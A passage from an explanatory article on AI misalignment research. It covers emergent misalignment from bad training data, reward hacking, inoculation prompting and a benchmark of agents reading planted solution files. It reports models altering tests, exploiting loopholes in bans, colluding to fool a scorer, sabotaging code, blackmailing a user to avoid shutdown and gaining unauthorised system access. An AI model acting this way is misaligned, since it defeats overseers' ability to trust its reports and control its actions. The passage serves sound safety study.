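| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good chat answers | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat answers | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
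| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

The last row shows that the teaching version, earlier found to be harmless, had only seemed so because nobody had asked the test questions in a teaching context. The effect depends on the model, and GPT-4o showed hardly any of it.

Mixing good and bad examples mostly hid the problem, while training on 10,000 good answers after the bad ones removed nearly all of it. The linear model suggests why some of it can survive. Training changes w only along the vectors of the training examples. If a cue adds a component perpendicular to all of these vectors, training on good chat answers does not change the weight on that component.

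Looking inside a model may reveal problems that ordinary tests miss. Wang and colleagues found that activity along the toxic persona direction increased when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still gave no misaligned answers to their questions. Dubiński and colleagues also trained on 5% bad data and found misaligned answers to questions that contained a cue. The two experiments used different data, so the internal signal may not have the same cause as the misaligned answers to cued questions.

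Researchers deliberately created all the misaligned models in these experiments as test cases. The experiments show that further training can hide misalignment, but not how common hidden misalignment is in released models.

### Reward hacking and inoculation

Bad behaviour can also arise in normal development, when reinforcement learning rewards it by mistake. For example, an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, might earn a reward when its program passes a set of tests. It can write a correct program, or it can alter the tests so that a faulty one passes. Researchers call the second approach reward hacking.

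In November 2025, Anthropic published a study that linked reward hacking with emergent misalignment. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the researchers gave a test model information about ways to cheat and trained it on real coding environments used in the development of Claude. Once the model learned to cheat, its misalignment rose sharply on every test, including tests for sabotaging safety research.

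According to The Decoder's *Strict anti hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage*, standard safety training with human feedback then made the model behave well in conversation but left it misaligned in programming tasks. The experiments with cues had produced the same split.

Wang and colleagues found a weaker effect when they trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. The model gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions, but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

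Anthropic's remedy, called inoculation, was to add an instruction during training saying that cheating is allowed. The model may still learn to cheat, but cheating is no longer disobedience, so it does less to reinforce a generally malicious character. This reduced the wider misalignment. A strict instruction not to cheat increased it, as The Decoder reported in its headline. A model that cheats despite that instruction is also learning to disobey.

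Inoculation is meant to stop a fault from spreading to other behaviour, and the fault itself needs other measures. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used it in training its production models, and they tested whether it leaves behind triggers for misaligned behaviour. They trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction telling it to do so. When they later put the same instruction before unrelated questions, 21.6% of the answers were misaligned. The figure was 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written its own training answers, as a model does in reinforcement learning.

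Even a prompt that means the opposite of the inoculating instruction can trigger the bad behaviour. In another test, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and the inoculating instruction was to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the inoculated models hardly ever called themselves Hitler without the instruction but almost always did with it. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the behaviour in some of them. A different inoculating instruction worked much better, so the result depends heavily on the wording.

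### The nearest unblocked strategy

Blocking one cheat may simply lead a model to another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, makes the general argument in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. Suppose an AI system chooses whichever plan scores highest on some measure U:

1. The best plan under U turns out to be harmful.
2. The programmers subtract a penalty, P, from every plan that fits their description of the harm.
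3. The best plan under U − P looks acceptable.
4. The system becomes more capable and can consider more plans. The best one is now a harmful plan very similar to the first, just outside the programmers' description.

In Yudkowsky's example, programmers tell an AI system to make people happy, and it plans to give them heroin. When they forbid heroin, it switches to cocaine, and when they forbid every known drug, it looks for a new one. When they forbid it to drug people by force, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin.

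The argument has three conditions. The system must search for plans based on their results, the world must offer too many similar plans for anyone to list, and the programmers must lack an exact definition of what they want. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition because we can check every square. Chess fails the third because the rules define a win exactly.

Fixing failures one at a time helps less when a system searches for the highest-scoring option. If a system makes ten equally common errors at random, fixing nine of them prevents 90% of its failures. But if it has ten ways to cheat that all score better than honest work, and it always finds the best one left, blocking nine doesn't reduce cheating, because the system will use the tenth. Yudkowsky therefore prefers systems that choose only from approved kinds of plan, instead of from everything not yet forbidden.

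In a comment below the article, a critic whom Yudkowsky addresses as Paul largely accepts the reasoning but doubts it will matter. He thinks a system built to maximise X with an improvised penalty for Y is so clearly doomed that sensible people will build something else. Yudkowsky replies that they may disagree about whether advanced systems will maximise anything over a rich set of options.

The evidence from language models is mixed. Training on fewer than 150 good answers nearly eliminated the emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, although Yudkowsky had expected that a set of labelled examples would be unlikely to convey what people want. The model already had a general idea of good behaviour, and its training no longer rewarded bad answers. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a model is still rewarded for cheating that the grader misses.

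### Forbidding a cheat more and more precisely

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tested five released models with increasingly specific warnings and bans. For each of 89 programming tasks, they put the solution and the grading tests in a folder named "admin" that the agent could open, and software recorded every access to these files. The first column of results is for the original task with no warning. The other instructions warned against unintended solutions in general, warned of an information leak, banned access to files with solutions or tests, or named the folder and banned reading it.

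| Model | No warning | General warning | Leak warning | Solutions and tests banned | Folder banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

For four of the models, the general warning roughly halved the cheating, and more precise instructions nearly ended it. This is a better result than the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument implies for a perfect optimiser. But a developer can give such precise instructions only after discovering the cheat, so Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic case.

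Some runs closely resemble Yudkowsky's story. When told not to read the folder's contents, GLM-5.2 ran the files in it and then reasoned that the ban covered reading but not running. After the leak warning, Claude Opus 5 looked up the method in the solution file because it reasoned that the real leak was the answer in the test file. Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated more when the ban named the folder than when it covered all solutions and tests, which suggests that describing the purpose of a ban can work better than naming one forbidden item.

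The experiment is not fully conclusive because the software recorded only access to the planted files. A model that cheated in some other way, without opening the folder, counted as honest. The first column may also include some innocent cases. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them.

How often a model cheats in one way is a poor guide to how often it cheats in another. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models on two other benchmarks. The models cheated in 78–100% of cases on one, where the tests contradicted the task, and in at most 2% on the other. GLM-5.2 opened the folder more often than the other three, but it cheated least on the contradictory tests.

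Rejecting a cheat may also fail to stop it from spreading between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and more than 20,000 agents, which could see their teammates' submissions. After seeing a cheat that had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. On a new problem with no earlier submissions to copy, the cheating rate was 70% among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% among those who had seen none. These agents picked up the habit from what they read, without any change to their weights.

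### Cheating by current models

Rates of cheating now vary greatly between released models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. In one, an agent must free up space in a shared file store, and some agents delete a file that another team is still using. The figures below come from the tracker and from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

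| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The low rates at the top show that highly capable models need not cheat often. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, though the uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is wide, from 1.2% to 7.8%. The tracker doesn't show whether developers achieved these rates by training against particular cheats or by changing what they reward.

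The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. CyberScoop adds that more capable models were not more likely to cheat, and that the researchers suspect the methods used in training. When a user challenged the models about breaking the rules, the models said this was wrong in less than half of cases.

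A low rate of bad behaviour in tests is less reassuring if a model behaves well only because it expects a grader to approve. In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined training checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of several frontier models. Some reasoned explicitly about what the grader wanted, and reinforcement learning could make this more common as training went on. Penalising such a model for one cheat may teach it what the grader can detect instead of teaching it not to cheat.

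The same month, OpenAI agents on a cybersecurity benchmark worked together to find a general way to fool its scorer, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Other failures have little to do with graders. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe frontier models that sabotaged code or assisted fraud in test scenarios. A year earlier, the same researchers had reported models that blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Training only against the failures known then would not have directly addressed the new ones.

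Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Claude models being tested without their cybersecurity safeguards gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company attributes these incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In a later assessment, it admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe, and said that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

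The company has added tests for these behaviours, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. It has also renewed its efforts to repair or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour. Repairing an environment removes the reward for a cheat and reduces the incentive to find a similar one, but developers must first notice the fault.
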